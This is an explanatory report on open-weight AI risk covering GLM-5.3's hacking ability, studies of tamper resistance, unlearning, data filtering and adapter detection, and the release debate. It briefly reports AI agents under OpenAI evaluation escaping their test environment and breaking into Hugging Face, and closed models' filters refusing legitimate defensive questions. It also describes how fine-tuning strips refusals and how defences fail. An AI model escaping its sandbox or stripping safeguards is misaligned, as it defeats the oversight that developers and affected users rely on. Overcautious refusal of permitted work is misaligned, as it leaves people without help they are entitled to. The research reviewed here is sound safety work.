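Defenders also benefit from this ability. Fasano and colleagues acknowledge this, and say that trusted users of Mythos Preview found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software. A small software company that can't access a restricted US model can still run GLM-5.3 on its own code.

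### Has the feared damage arrived?

Saxe worries about criminals running teams of AI agents that break into networks, stay hidden and spread, with only occasional human attention. Axios reports that security researchers also worry that automated and personalized attacks are becoming cheap enough for many more people to carry out. These are forecasts of harm, but the tests of GLM-5.3 make them more plausible than they were a year earlier.

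Nathan Lambert, who argues that open models help balance attack and defence, thought the fears were exaggerated. In "The cyber risk discourse is broken", published in October 2026, he pointed out that GLM-5.3's weights had been public for over a month and that there was "little public evidence that much has changed". He also suggested that the world would have been more or less fine if Anthropic had accidentally released Mythos Preview in April. He expected more security incidents, but thought risk would accelerate rather than jump suddenly.

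A run of severe vulnerabilities then emerged in widely used software, including the programming language PHP and the code-hosting service GitLab, and people began calling it "Black October". In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) largely stood by his argument but admitted he was "nervous about it". He conceded that "fine" understated the expense and disruption of forcing a whole industry to change how it handles software.

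Finding a flaw is only one step in an attack. Epoch AI used GLM-5.3 to build a website that could take files from the computer of any Firefox user who visited it. A criminal would still have to get people to visit such a site before Firefox's developers fixed the flaw, then make money from the files.

Nanos, Cloutier and colleagues (2026), in *Cybersecurity Monday*, list incidents from November that include $6.34 billion in losses at the cryptocurrency exchange Binance and breaches at the password manager 1Password and a US Air Force cloud service. They don't link any of these to an open-weight model, altered or not. Their list also includes failures that didn't require an attacker, such as a router upgrade that led the US aviation authority to halt flights.

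In *Why Everything Is Suddenly Breaking All at Once*, Thompson (2026) blames a combination of attackers using AI, computer systems neglected for years and companies rushing out fixes that break things.

Lambert's original claim has therefore proved only partly right. Public infrastructure had not collapsed by early December, more than three months after the release, but the calm he described in early October didn't last. Nobody can yet say how much open-weight models contributed to ending it.

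### Why misuse of private copies is hard to count

When someone misuses a hosted model, the company that runs it has a record of the conversation. Saxe notes that Anthropic was able to document criminals using its service for hacking, as well as what it called the first AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign. Nobody has such a record for a model on a criminal's own server, so closed models may appear in more incident reports even if criminals prefer open ones.

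Victims usually can't tell whether an attacker used an altered model. A company that suffers a break-in may find the attacker's code and the stolen accounts, but a working exploit looks much the same whether GLM-5.3, Claude or a person wrote it. Even if investigators identify the model, they still have to work out whether someone had altered it. Specialists who had followed the CopyCop network for over a year could say only that it was "likely" using two particular versions of Llama.

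Misuse also takes time to discover. Meta released Llama 3 in April 2024, and Recorded Future published its findings on CopyCop in September 2025. The delay could have been as long as 17 months, though CopyCop probably didn't switch to Llama 3 on the day it was released. GLM-5.3 has been public for less than four months, so any misuse of it may not have been discovered yet.

How much a lack of reports should reassure anyone depends on the kind of harm. Suppose you think there is a 50 per cent chance that criminals are using altered copies for fraud, and that if they are, there is a 20 per cent chance of someone publicly proving it within three months. If three months pass without a report, the probability falls only to

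(0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5) ≈ 0.44

If the chance of discovery were 90 per cent, it would fall to 0.09. The numbers are invented, but they illustrate why both sides can read too much into the same lack of reports. A hospital network or power grid failing for weeks would be hard to miss, so the absence of such disasters is evidence against the most dramatic predictions. It is much weaker evidence about scams, stolen passwords or targeted spying.

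Open models are not the only possible cause of a rise in cybercrime. Closed models improved over the same months, defenders were searching much harder for flaws, and hurried repairs caused failures of their own. To separate these causes, investigators would need evidence such as exposed servers like the ones UpGuard found, or model files on seized computers.

Harm from personas is even harder to count, because it often leaves no incident to investigate. Someone whose AI companion gradually encourages them to avoid their friends may never complain, and may not know that anyone designed it to behave that way. Researchers could learn more by surveying users or testing popular companion models, but neither method would cover a persona that someone has trained and keeps on their own computer.

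## Can developers make released weights resist or reveal changes?

Developers can make some changes to released weights slower or more expensive, but no published defence reliably stops a determined person from retraining a model. The most promising defence is filtering dangerous material out of the training text, which can prevent a model from learning rare technical knowledge. Filtering probably can't prevent a manipulative or hateful persona, because that needs little more than ordinary language skill. Methods for detecting changes are better at tracing where a model came from than at proving what someone has done to it.

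### Protection before, during and after training

Refusal training stays with a downloaded model, but fine-tuning removes it cheaply and leaves the knowledge behind the refusals in place.

Data filtering is meant to keep hazardous knowledge out of a model from the start. If the training data doesn't explain how to grow a dangerous microbe, someone who removes the model's refusals will get little help with growing one. Unlearning adjusts a finished model's weights until the model no longer shows some piece of knowledge. It is much cheaper than training a new model, and a developer can use it after a safety test has revealed a problem.

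Tamper-resistant training prepares a model for later attempts to modify it. In a typical version, the developer fine-tunes a copy of the model as a hostile user might, sees how the copy changes, and adjusts the original so that the same fine-tuning would have less effect. The developer repeats this many times before release.

Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) report in *Preemptive LLM Unlearning Against Forbidden Capability Acquisition via Gradient Sealing* that unlearning alone doesn't give this protection, because it changes what the model says now but not how readily it would learn from new examples. They applied several unlearning methods to a small Qwen model, then trained the model on new facts about the same subjects. With one method, a score for how readily the model reproduced those facts rose from 0.032 to 0.257.

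Their remedy is to train a throwaway copy of the model on a sample of the forbidden material and note which units respond most. In the original, they then push those units into a range where they pass on almost no training signal. In a preliminary test, blocking learning through the most responsive tenth of the units cut what the model learned by only 24 per cent, though this was better than blocking random units. In the team's own tests, the full method resisted retraining better than ordinary unlearning did.

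Such defences have usually disappointed in outside tests. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, note that inventors often report that their defences withstand training on thousands of examples or more. When other teams tried to break them, the best held for only several hundred training steps, which can take minutes.

### What TamperBench found

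Researchers had been testing their defences in different ways, which made the results hard to compare. Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) ran the same tests on 21 open-weight models in *TAMPERBENCH*. The models had up to 8 billion parameters, and five were versions of Llama 3 8B that other researchers had hardened against tampering. The team tampered with each model in nine ways, two of which imitated well-meant fine-tuning, and searched for the most damaging settings for each.

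The harm scores come from StrongREJECT, which rates each answer to a harmful request from 0 to 1. A refusal scores about 0, and an answer that complies scores higher the more specific and convincing it is. A model's result is an average over many requests, so a model that scores 0.74 may have complied with more than 74 per cent of them but given some vague answers.

The team also counted a tampered model only if its score on MMLU-Pro, a difficult test of knowledge and reasoning, fell by no more than 10 per cent. A model that had scored 50 per cent had to keep at least 45. Without this limit, the results could have included models that agreed to everything but had become useless. In one case, tampering cut Qwen3-8B's score from 59 to 18 per cent.

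Even with the cap, the worst-case harmfulness score was above 0.74 for all 21 models. Undefended models with 7 or 8 billion parameters reached between 0.86 and 0.90. These models also averaged between 0.82 and 0.85 across all the hostile kinds of tampering, so a modifier would not have to search hard for an effective method.

The best of the five hardened models lowered the worst case by 0.12, but even before anyone tampered with it, it scored only about 0.18 on MMLU-Pro, compared with 0.45 for the ordinary version. Few people would choose to download a model that had lost more than half its score. Hossain and colleagues then themselves applied each of seven published defences to three models, and none withstood the full set of tests while keeping the model useful.

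Larger models were no safer. In shorter tests, Qwen3-32B reached 0.88 and Llama 3 70B reached 0.93.

Some defences did work against much milder tampering. With carefully chosen settings, one cut the harmfulness score of a mildly tampered Qwen3-8B from 0.56 to 0.07. Against full-strength tampering, every version tuned this way left the model with a score of at least 0.82. A defence like this might protect a company whose fine-tuning data contains a few bad examples, but it would not stop someone who wants a harmful model.

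TamperBench covers refusals, and its experiments did not include models that never learned dangerous knowledge. It also doesn't measure persona, so a model that had become contemptuous of its users but still refused to help with crimes would score close to 0.

### Why removed knowledge comes back

In *Selective Capability Removal in Open-Weight Models*, Proud and Fram (2026) require unlearning to remove the chosen ability, survive later tampering and leave neighbouring skills intact. The researchers, who work at the AI company Reflection, used harmless stand-ins for dangerous abilities, such as knowing capital cities or writing Perl programs. None of the methods they published results for in November 2026 met all three requirements.

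Some knowledge was only hidden. Two versions of Qwen3-8B refused all 159 test questions about geography. But when they had to say yes or no to possible answers suggested by a weaker model, they picked the right one 91 per cent of the time if it was on the list, compared with 96 per cent for the unaltered model. This is limited evidence of hidden knowledge, because the weaker model's most frequent suggestion was right about as often over the whole set. The result was clearer for a different editing method. After its deepest edits, the models were worse at completing sentences with the right fact, but yes-or-no questions still recovered every fact tested.

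Skills were hard to remove cleanly. In one run that edited every layer of Qwen3-8B, the share of Perl problems it solved fell gradually to 46 per cent and then dropped to 11 per cent within six training steps. Other runs with broad edits often damaged the model's ability to write Bash, another programming language, before they removed enough Perl. Editing a single layer caused less damage and met the limits on side effects in all five runs, but each of those five models regained at least half of its lost Perl performance after training on eight examples.

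Proud and Fram also tested four methods that locate the weights or internal features holding a fact before deleting it. None clearly beat less targeted editing. They conclude that unlearning after training "cannot carry an open-weight safety case on its own today". Their models had at most 8 billion parameters and none of the tasks was dangerous, so the finding applies to current methods and doesn't prove that unlearning can never work.

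### Filtering before training

Filtering the training data has held up better. In *Deep Ignorance*, first released in August 2025, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2026) trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch. They trained some on the full text and others on text from which they had removed material related to biological threats.

Their filter had two stages. The first flagged any document containing at least two suspect terms from a keyword list. In the second, a small language model could check the flagged documents and keep the harmless ones, such as a health leaflet about washing your hands. The strictest version skipped the second stage and removed about 8 per cent of the documents. Filtering took a day and a half on 80 H100s and used less than 1 per cent of the computation needed to train a model. At late November prices, the filtering would cost about $8,500.

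The filtered models did about as well as the unfiltered one on general tests. They scored close to chance on biology questions used as a proxy for dangerous knowledge when they had to complete a statement without seeing a list of options. O'Brien and colleagues then trained them on up to 300 million tokens of the kind of text that had been filtered out, over 10,000 steps. Their scores improved but stayed well below the unfiltered model's. Defences added after training failed far earlier.

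Casper said in a statement published by the University of Oxford that the filtered model "had no basis for acquiring dangerous capabilities, even after further training attempts". This overstates the result. O'Brien writes in *Kyle O'Brien's Shortform*, a series of forum posts, that performance can improve with further training.

The computing for that training costs too little to deter anyone. By the rule of thumb used earlier, training a model of this size on 300 million tokens takes under nine hours on one H100 and costs about $25. The text is harder to get. O'Brien and colleagues used an existing research collection of 24,453 documents, part of a project that cost over $200,000. They suggest that someone who wanted truly dangerous material might have to spend tens of thousands of dollars and find experts to help, though nobody knows how good the material would need to be.

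A filtered model can also use knowledge it wasn't trained on if someone supplies it in the prompt. When the researchers included a scientific abstract containing the answer, the filtered models answered well. A separate defence that scrambles the model's internal activity on the forbidden topic prevented this, but no combination of defences worked when the researchers both fine-tuned the model and supplied the text. Filtering therefore protects less well against misuse of information that people can find with a search engine.

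Other evidence is mixed. O'Brien notes that Anthropic reported similar success with filtering while OpenAI did not, and Casper and colleagues suspect that the details of the filter matter. People who replied to O'Brien's post doubted that filtering would keep more capable models ignorant, since they might work out the missing facts from general chemistry and biology. The 6.9-billion-parameter models were too weak to settle that question.

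### Is the resistance real?

In *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (October 2026) challenged the main result of *Deep Ignorance*. They argue that a model's ignorance does not predict how quickly it can learn.

A model that has no knowledge of a task can still learn it in one training step. For example, a model might compute ax, where x is the input and a is its only weight. If a is 0, the output is always 0 and contains no information about the right answer. But if the right answer is x, one training step of the right size can change a to 1, which makes the output correct for every input.

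Two models that always give the same outputs can also learn at different speeds if their weights differ. Suppose part of a network multiplies its input by a and then by b. The pairs a = 2, b = 3 and a = 12, b = 0.5 both multiply the input by 6, so they give the same output. But in a small training step, the product ab changes in proportion to a² + b². That sum is 13 for the first pair and 144.25 for the second, so the second starts learning about 11 times faster.

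Rosati and colleagues used a similar approach to rewrite the weights of O'Brien and colleagues' models without changing the models' behaviour. This needed no extra data or training. They then trained the rewritten models on the stand-in biology questions. The table gives average accuracy over three runs, after 293 training steps.

| Model | Accuracy on training questions | Accuracy on new questions |
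|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered, original weights | 68.9% | 60.0% |
| Filtered, original weights | 58.5% | 45.3% |
| Filtered, rewritten to learn faster | 69.3% | 54.0% |
| Unfiltered, rewritten to learn slower | 61.5% | 42.7% |

On the training questions, rewriting the filtered model's weights erased its disadvantage. Rewriting the unfiltered model's weights made it look as resistant as a filtered one, although it had been trained on all the biology text. Rosati and colleagues call the resistance in *Deep Ignorance* "simply artifacts" of how the weights were written.

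The figures don't fully support that. Accuracy on new questions is the better measure of regained knowledge, since a model can memorize the questions it trains on. On that measure, the rewritten filtered model closed about 60 per cent of the gap and remained 6 points behind. With only three runs, which differed by several points, the remaining gap could be due to chance. The filtered model was also rewritten to learn faster, while the unfiltered one was not. If a similar rewrite also sped up the unfiltered model, that model would regain part of its lead. The runs were also far shorter than the 10,000 steps in *Deep Ignorance*.

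The strongest defense of filtering, though, is that rewriting the weights helps a modifier learn faster from text they already have but can't supply text they lack. If good material on a dangerous subject is scarce, a modifier who starts with a filtered model still has to find it, whereas an unfiltered model already contains it. Rosati and colleagues accept that filtering can still be useful but object to treating missing information as a guarantee.

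This reply has a limit too, because only the first team has to collect the data. Everyone else can download its retrained model.

### Can filtering prevent a harmful persona?

A model can learn a hateful or manipulative persona from ordinary writing, without rare facts. It can learn contempt from comment sections, flattery from novels, and manipulation from a story about a controlling husband who makes his wife doubt herself. To remove all of this from the training data, a developer would have to remove much of what people have written about one another, and the model would then be less able to help someone in a marriage like that.

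The available evidence fits this reasoning. O'Brien and colleagues tested models that another team had trained on text from which toxic and other harmful content had been filtered. These models were not consistently harder to fine-tune into bad behaviour than unfiltered ones. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise knowledge, which comes from a small share of documents, but not for what they call propensities, such as toxicity or willingness to comply with harmful requests. Casper and colleagues reach the same view in their survey of the field.

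Removing bad examples from training data can even backfire. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) cites earlier findings that models which see less toxic text in pre-training become worse at recognizing it. But in the paper's own experiments, models trained on data with a subject filtered out could still learn to refuse questions about it, at least when the filter removed individual words or word fragments rather than whole documents.

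None of these studies tried to turn a filtered model into a manipulative companion, so the claim that filtering would fail to prevent one is an inference from the results on toxicity and refusals. Two findings reported earlier strengthen that inference. First, Lu and colleagues found that much of the structure of personas is already present in a base model. Second, filtering hinders a modifier mainly when the removed data is hard to replace, as it would be for a biological weapon, but another model can write thousands of in-character answers for a persona for less than $10.

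Filtering could still limit what a harmful persona can do. A model posing as a chemistry mentor for a terrorist group would be less dangerous if it knew no relevant chemistry, though it could be just as good at winning a teenager's trust.

Changing the training text may do more to improve a model's character at release than to protect that character from retraining. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) compared removing discussion of AI from the training text with adding invented examples of AI behaving well. Once the examples were added, removing the discussion of AI brought only marginal further gains.

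Tamper-resistant training faces a different problem with personas, though this is again an inference. A developer can list the kinds of request a model should always refuse and train it to keep refusing them, but nobody can list every harmful character. The developer would also have to stop people from turning the model into a companion that exploits lonely people, while still letting them turn it into a warm and patient tutor, and the two may sound alike for most of a conversation.

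### Protecting people who want protection

Some of the best results are for users who don't want to make a model hostile and will take any precaution that works, such as a hospital fine-tuning a model on its own records. In TamperBench, one hardened version of Llama 3 8B scored 0.26 for harmfulness after benign fine-tuning, compared with 0.35 for the ordinary version, but it gave no real protection against malicious tampering.

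Drake and Eberstadt tested precautions against emergent misalignment, in which training on narrow bad data makes a model broadly hostile. Inoculation prompting, which openly requests the bad behaviour during training, cut misaligned answers from 4.75 per cent to zero in Qwen2.5-32B, while the model's score for coherent code rose from 65 to 87 per cent. Drake and Eberstadt also reduced misalignment by preventing training from changing the model along its "hostile persona" direction.

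The researchers also ranked four harmful datasets by risk, based on how much the hostile persona would help the model fit the examples in each. The ranking matched the order of the datasets by how much misalignment they caused. This method could help a company decide which data to check first, but four datasets is a small test, since a random ranking would be right one time in 24.

Precautions can also increase misalignment. Training on bad medical advice made the 32-billion-parameter model worse. When a 7-billion-parameter model was trained on such advice, steering it away from the hostile direction during training roughly doubled its share of misaligned answers, from 24 to 50 per cent. A fine-tuner should therefore test the finished model even after taking a precaution that worked elsewhere.

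These methods work only if the fine-tuner chooses to use them. Someone who wants a hostile model will leave out the inoculation prompt and ignore the risk ranking. A model host could make such precautions standard in its own fine-tuning service, but not on a computer someone else controls.

### Reading an adapter for its purpose

If developers can't prevent a change, they or a model host may still be able to spot it. Testing for changes by chatting with a model is slow, and a bad persona may appear only in certain conversations. Roi Paul, an independent researcher, examined the adapter's weights instead.

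In *Spectral Geometry of LoRA Adapters Encodes Training Objective and Predicts Harmful Compliance*, Paul (2026) made 38 adapters for a Llama model with 3 billion parameters. Ten came from ordinary fine-tuning, and 14 came from DPO runs meant to make the model either less harmless or less helpful. Most of the others were made by writing steering directions directly into an adapter, without training. For each adapter, Paul multiplied the matrices B and A to get the correction, then recorded its size, how many directions it used, and how closely its main directions matched those of the ordinary adapters. Paul then trained a simple statistical program to sort the adapters using these measurements.

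The program separated ordinary adapters from altered ones without a mistake, but it may partly have learned to recognize DPO, because many of the altered adapters were trained with DPO and the ordinary ones were trained to imitate good answers. It also distinguished the "less harmless" DPO adapters from the "less helpful" ones, which is more impressive because their training differed only in its aim.

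The tests were also very small, with two to five adapters of each type. If a test has three adapters of one type and two of another, a random ranking will separate them perfectly one time in ten. A second analysis that used all the DPO adapters also separated the two aims, so luck is unlikely to explain all of the results.

The program failed completely on a training method that wasn't in its training data. When trained only on ordinary and DPO adapters, it rated every adapter made by steering as healthier than every DPO adapter. The steering adapters made the model produce gibberish, so they may not be a fair test. But a host can't assume that a detector trained on one method will work on another, and whoever modifies the model can choose the method.

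Suspicious numbers were only loosely linked to harm. Models with "less harmless" adapters complied with 26.6 per cent of harmful requests, compared with 11.2 per cent for ordinary adapters. Models with "less helpful" adapters complied with 15.3 per cent, only slightly more than with ordinary ones, though the program flagged these adapters as confidently as the "less harmless" ones. None of the adapters gave the model a working manipulative or sycophantic persona, so nobody knows whether this approach could detect one.

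At best, such a program could tell a model host which uploads to examine. As an invented example, suppose 100 of 10,000 adapters on a site are harmful, and the program catches 90 per cent of them while wrongly flagging 5 per cent of the rest. It would flag 90 harmful adapters and 495 harmless ones, so a host that deleted every flagged adapter would mostly be deleting harmless work.

A host can recover a merged adapter's changes by subtracting the original weights from the merged model, but saving that model at ordinary precision rounds off small changes. In Proud and Fram's tests on eight adapters that removed refusals, rounding erased 37 to 41 per cent of the changes to individual weights but barely affected the models' behaviour. A detector trained on clean adapters might misread the changes that remained.

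Proud and Fram also worked with models trained to add a standard notice of tampering to their answers when an edit suppresses their refusals. This could warn a user who unknowingly downloads an altered copy. A hostile modifier could presumably train the model to stop adding the notice, and a persona change that left refusals alone might never trigger it.

### Fingerprints and signatures

A fingerprint links a derivative model to its source. Training normally starts from random numbers, so two networks trained separately end up with very different weights even if they behave alike, while fine-tuning usually changes the weights only slightly. Casper and colleagues describe statistical tests that use this difference to judge whether two models were trained independently, and others that reconstruct a family tree of models from their weights alone.

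Such a test could help a developer show that a company had built a product on its model in breach of the licence. It could also help investigators who had obtained, for example, the model files from one of CopyCop's servers to say with more confidence which model the propaganda network had started from. They would still need other evidence to show who had modified the model and what they had changed.

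The tests work best when each model is derived directly from one earlier model. Casper and colleagues warn that the tests don't yet deal well with models made by averaging several others, or with a new model trained to imitate an old one's answers. Checking every model on a site the size of Hugging Face would take millions of comparisons. Like any statistical test, these can also link unrelated models or miss related ones, which matters if someone's account or a court case depends on the result.

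Developers can also deliberately add a fingerprint, called a watermark, to a model. Some watermarks are faint patterns in the weights and others are unusual responses to secret prompts. Casper and colleagues report that fine-tuning, compression and merging can make current watermarks undetectable. So although a detected watermark is good evidence of where a model came from, the absence of one is only weak evidence that the model came from somewhere else.

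A digital signature lets people reliably check whether a model file is the one the developer released. The developer runs the file through a public formula that produces a short code, then signs the code with a secret key. Anyone who downloads the file can recalculate the code and check the signature with the developer's public key. If someone has altered even one of 8 billion weights, the check fails.

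A valid signature shows that a downloaded model file is exactly what the key holder signed. It doesn't show that the model is safe, because a developer can sign an unsafe model and a modifier can sign an altered one with a different key. A missing signature isn't evidence of wrongdoing, because most people who publish harmless derivatives don't have the original developer's key.

A developer might also want to prove how it trained a model, for example that it filtered out certain documents. Cryptographic proofs of training could in principle show this to a regulator without revealing the data, but Casper and colleagues say they still require too much computation for large models.

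Checking a signature or fingerprint requires access to the weights file. A parent whose child uses a tutoring app sees only the tutor's replies, so they have to trust the company that runs the app to say which model it uses and what it has changed.

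## Should developers release weights that anyone can alter?

Releasing weights is easy to defend when altered copies would let people do little that they can't already do, as with most small chat models. It is much harder to defend when a model is much better than every earlier open model at something dangerous, unless the developer has first tested what the model can do after it has been altered. Developers rarely publish such tests, and the best-known ones don't cover harmful personas.

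### What people gain from weights they can alter

Tse and colleagues list four benefits of releasing weights: outside scrutiny, research, wider use and a broader spread of power. In research, for example, Lu and colleagues needed to read models' internal activity to find the direction that separates the default Assistant from bards and tricksters. An ordinary hosted service doesn't reveal that activity. Casper and colleagues credit the release of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model, with letting independent researchers do safety work on a model close to the frontier.

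Privacy is another reason to release weights. A hospital that runs a model on its own machines doesn't have to send patients' notes to an AI company, and the model keeps working when the internet connection fails. Open weights also help people whom large companies have little reason to serve. A firm with a billion users may never improve its model's answers in a language with 50,000 speakers, but a local university could use an adapter to do so.

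Open weights can also help when a closed model refuses a legitimate request. Security filters, for example, can easily block someone investigating an attack as if they were planning one. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems. Baptista and Chen report for Reuters that Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 in its defence. According to Newsroom America's *Anthropic Warns Z.ai's GLM-5.3 Poses Cyberattack Risk* (2026), the company turned to an open model because its questions about the attack had set off the closed models' security filters.

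Some of these benefits don't require public weights. A developer could give vetted researchers special access, and people could use a hosted fine-tuning service to train a model in a minority language. But nobody can run a model privately without its weights, and a company that hosts fine-tuning can refuse any change it dislikes.

### Correction or tampering?

DeepSeek-R1 is a well-known case of outsiders changing a developer's choices. The model avoided some political subjects, such as the 1989 killings around Tiananmen Square, or repeated the Chinese government's position on them. In February 2025 Perplexity, an American AI search company, retrained it to answer questions about these subjects. Perplexity published the new weights as R1 1776, named after the year of the US Declaration of Independence.

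Perplexity described its retraining of the model as removing censorship. A Chinese regulator could just as easily call it removing safeguards, since a foreign company had trained the model to answer questions that its developer had taught it to decline. Both descriptions fit. The CopyCop network also wanted a model without its developer's refusals, which it used to write propaganda.

The two changes are not equally good, because anyone can check an answer about Tiananmen Square against the historical record, and an invented news story would fail the same check. But a developer that publishes weights permits both changes, since it cannot later approve one and forbid the other. Better tamper resistance wouldn't solve this. If DeepSeek had been able to lock its model's behaviour, Perplexity could not have removed the censorship to make R1 1776.

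Personas raise the same problem in a milder form. A few companies decide how readily the most popular assistants contradict their users, joke with them or discuss religion. A religious school might want an AI tutor that treats the school's faith as true. Some parents would welcome this, and others would call it indoctrination. Supporters of open weights would rather leave that choice to the school than to a company in San Francisco or Beijing.

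### Why others favour restraint

One argument against releasing weights is that the developer cannot undo a mistake. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, and people outside the company found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI went back to an earlier version. Casper and colleagues contrast this with gpt-oss-120b, which had over 3 million downloads a month at the time of their paper. If gpt-oss-120b had shown the same fault, OpenAI could have published a better version but could not have recalled the copies people had already downloaded.

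Waiting is valuable because a company that delays a release by a month can learn something and still publish the weights. But during that month, a small security team may have no comparable tool that it is allowed to use.

The case for restraint in releasing weights is stronger because safeguards are easy to remove. People can cheaply strip out a model's refusals, and no published defence reliably prevents this. Tse and colleagues add that people can also remove the labels that identify text and images as AI-generated. A company that hosts a model can embed a hidden mark in everything the model produces, but someone running a private copy can leave the mark out, which makes fake news and scams harder to identify.

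Image generators are the clearest precedent. Casper and colleagues report that modified open-weight image models have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material. Chat models work differently, but this case shows that misuse of altered weights can become widespread.

### Added risk compared with what?

Marginal risk is the harm a release would add beyond what people can already do with existing tools. Tse and colleagues recommend comparing a new open model with both existing tools and closed models. If people can already get its abilities cheaply and easily, releasing it adds little risk. For example, a chatbot that explains how to pick a simple lock adds almost no risk, because many videos already show how.

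Both sides can accept this test and still disagree about a particular model, because the answer depends on the baseline. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports scores from Z.ai's own run of ExploitBench, which tests models on building working attacks. GLM-5.3 got 54.4 per cent. Z.ai scored the benchmark differently from Anthropic and CAISI, so its scores can be compared only with one another.

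| Baseline | Who could use it | Score | GLM-5.3's difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | Anyone, without monitoring | 24.4% | +30.0 points |
| Kimi K3 | Anyone, without monitoring | 32.2% | +22.2 points |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI's customers, through its service | 76.5% | −22.1 points |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Organizations vetted by Anthropic | 78.0% | −23.6 points |

GLM-5.3 added nothing new on this test compared with the closed models, but it was a large jump over earlier open models, which a criminal could run privately. The right baseline depends on how well closed models' safeguards work. The closed models are a fair baseline if criminals can easily get past the safeguards, but the earlier open models are a better one if the safeguards stop most criminals or at least get their accounts closed.

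People also disagree about whether delaying a release helps. CAISI found that GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, was about as good at hacking as Claude Opus 4.6, a closed model from February. If open models keep catching up this quickly, a company that withholds a model's weights probably delays the danger only until a competitor publishes a similar model. Someone who thinks defenders can't do much in that time will see little point in withholding the weights. UK AISI, by contrast, treats the gap between closed and open models as time for people with access to the best closed systems to prepare.

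Small risks can also add up. Suppose developers agree to publish any model that adds less than one percentage point to the yearly chance of a disastrous cyberattack, and each of ten successive releases adds 0.8 points. Every release passes, but together they add 8 points. The numbers are invented, but any test that measures each model's added risk only against the last release has this problem. Tse and colleagues recommend that developers periodically review the cumulative trend as well as each new model.

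A reassuring result can also go out of date quickly. In July the US and UK institutes tested Kimi K3 on 41 ExploitBench tasks, and it never ran arbitrary code, the most serious outcome. The best closed models, with their safeguards off, did so about 20 times on average. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* cited this as a sign that alarm about open models might exceed the threat. But by September GLM-5.3 was building complete exploits in Anthropic's version of the test.

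Tse and colleagues want stricter limits for open models than for closed ones with the same abilities, because more people can alter an open model and nobody monitors its use. But they also suggest lighter checks for releases "well below the frontier", and they define the frontier as the best closed models. Lighter checks could let through a model that is weaker than every closed competitor but much more capable than anything a criminal can already run in private.

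### Who is on each side?

Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, is the most prominent defender of open weights. In July 2026, as officials in Washington debated how to respond to Kimi K3, Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and 22 others signed an open letter defending open-weight AI. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google did not sign (Constantin, 2026, *Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta back open AI. OpenAI didn't*). OpenAI has published the open-weight gpt-oss models and Google the Gemma models, so the missing signatures don't mean that all three companies oppose open weights.

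Nvidia's CEO, Jensen Huang, argues that restricting open models would weaken cybersecurity and concentrate power in a few closed providers. He also has a commercial reason to support open models. The Straits Times' *Nvidia’s CEO Jensen Huang defends open-weight AI models* (2026) points out that they are cheaper to use, which could leave more of the money spent on AI for hardware. Nvidia sells that hardware to almost everyone who runs AI models, regardless of who developed the models.

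Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, favours more caution. Anthropic sells access to closed models, which compete with cheap open ones. Hsiao (2026), in *Jensen Huang backs open-weight AI*, relays a report that OpenAI and Anthropic were lobbying for tighter controls. Stan (2026), in *Jensen Huang questioned Dario Amodei’s AI warnings at the White House*, describes how Huang later pressed Amodei there about his warnings.

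In August, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, linked to the GLM-5.3 launch page and warned that open models with hacking skills near the state of the art would probably "significantly accelerate the threat landscape". But OpenAI's own agents had broken into Hugging Face weeks earlier.

Chinese developers benefit from openness too. AI researchers like the open-weight models from Moonshot AI and Z.ai best, according to Interconnects' *GLM-5.2 is the step change for open agents*. That reputation is valuable to two companies that many Western customers had barely heard of a few years ago.

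Nathan Lambert, who writes Interconnects, supports open models and his career has been closely tied to them, but he has become nervous about their effect on cybersecurity. While at the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit that builds open models, he co-wrote *Open Character Training*, which describes a method for changing the personas of small open models. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic also co-wrote the paper, although Anthropic keeps its best models closed.

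Elizabeth Seger of the Tony Blair Institute, a policy organization, does not fully take either side. She calls preventing a mass concentration of power the clearest argument for open models. But she co-wrote Casper and colleagues' survey of the unsolved problems in making open models safe, and in 2023 she led a report on other ways to get the benefits of open-sourcing. Her position is easier to defend than a general rule for or against release, because both the risks and the benefits that require public weights vary by model.

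### Testing the altered model before release

An ordinary safety test measures how a model behaves as its developer made it. For an open model, the result is only a lower limit on the harm it might do, because anyone can alter it. In a worst-case test, the developer tampers with a copy before release and measures how dangerous the copy becomes.

OpenAI fine-tuned gpt-oss to be as capable as possible in two dangerous fields, biology and hacking, and compared it with closed and open models on tests in those fields. It published the results in *Estimating worst case frontier risks of open weight LLMs* on 5 August 2025, the day it released the models. This approach is more demanding than just removing the model's refusals, because the researchers also tried to add skills that the original lacked.

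The altered gpt-oss did worse than OpenAI's closed model o3, which was below the level OpenAI classes as high risk in either field. Compared with other open models, it might have slightly increased what people could do in biology, but it did not go substantially beyond the best of them. OpenAI says these results contributed to its decision to release the model.

The test was a good one, but OpenAI ran it on its own product, which it wanted to release. The comparison of the altered model with o3 also measured only ability. OpenAI could monitor people using o3 and close their accounts, so a slightly less capable open model might still have been more useful to a terrorist. The comparison with other open models avoids that problem, because nobody can monitor how people use those either.

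FAR.AI, a research group, has tried to make such testing routine. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues, 2025) defines the safety gap as the difference in a model's dangerous ability with and without its safeguards. It estimates dangerous ability by multiplying the share of test questions on a hazardous subject that the model gets right by the share of harmful requests that it agrees to answer. A model therefore scores high only if it both knows the subject well and complies with most harmful requests.

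The researchers tested Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 models with 0.5 billion to 405 billion parameters, using requests about biological weapons, chemical weapons and cyberattacks. The gap grew with model size. The invented figures below show how it can grow even if the larger model's refusals are just as strong.

| Model | Correct answers | Complies before | Complies after | Ability before | Ability after | Gap |
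|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 40% | 10% | 90% | 0.04 | 0.36 | 0.32 |
| Large | 80% | 10% | 90% | 0.08 | 0.72 | 0.64 |
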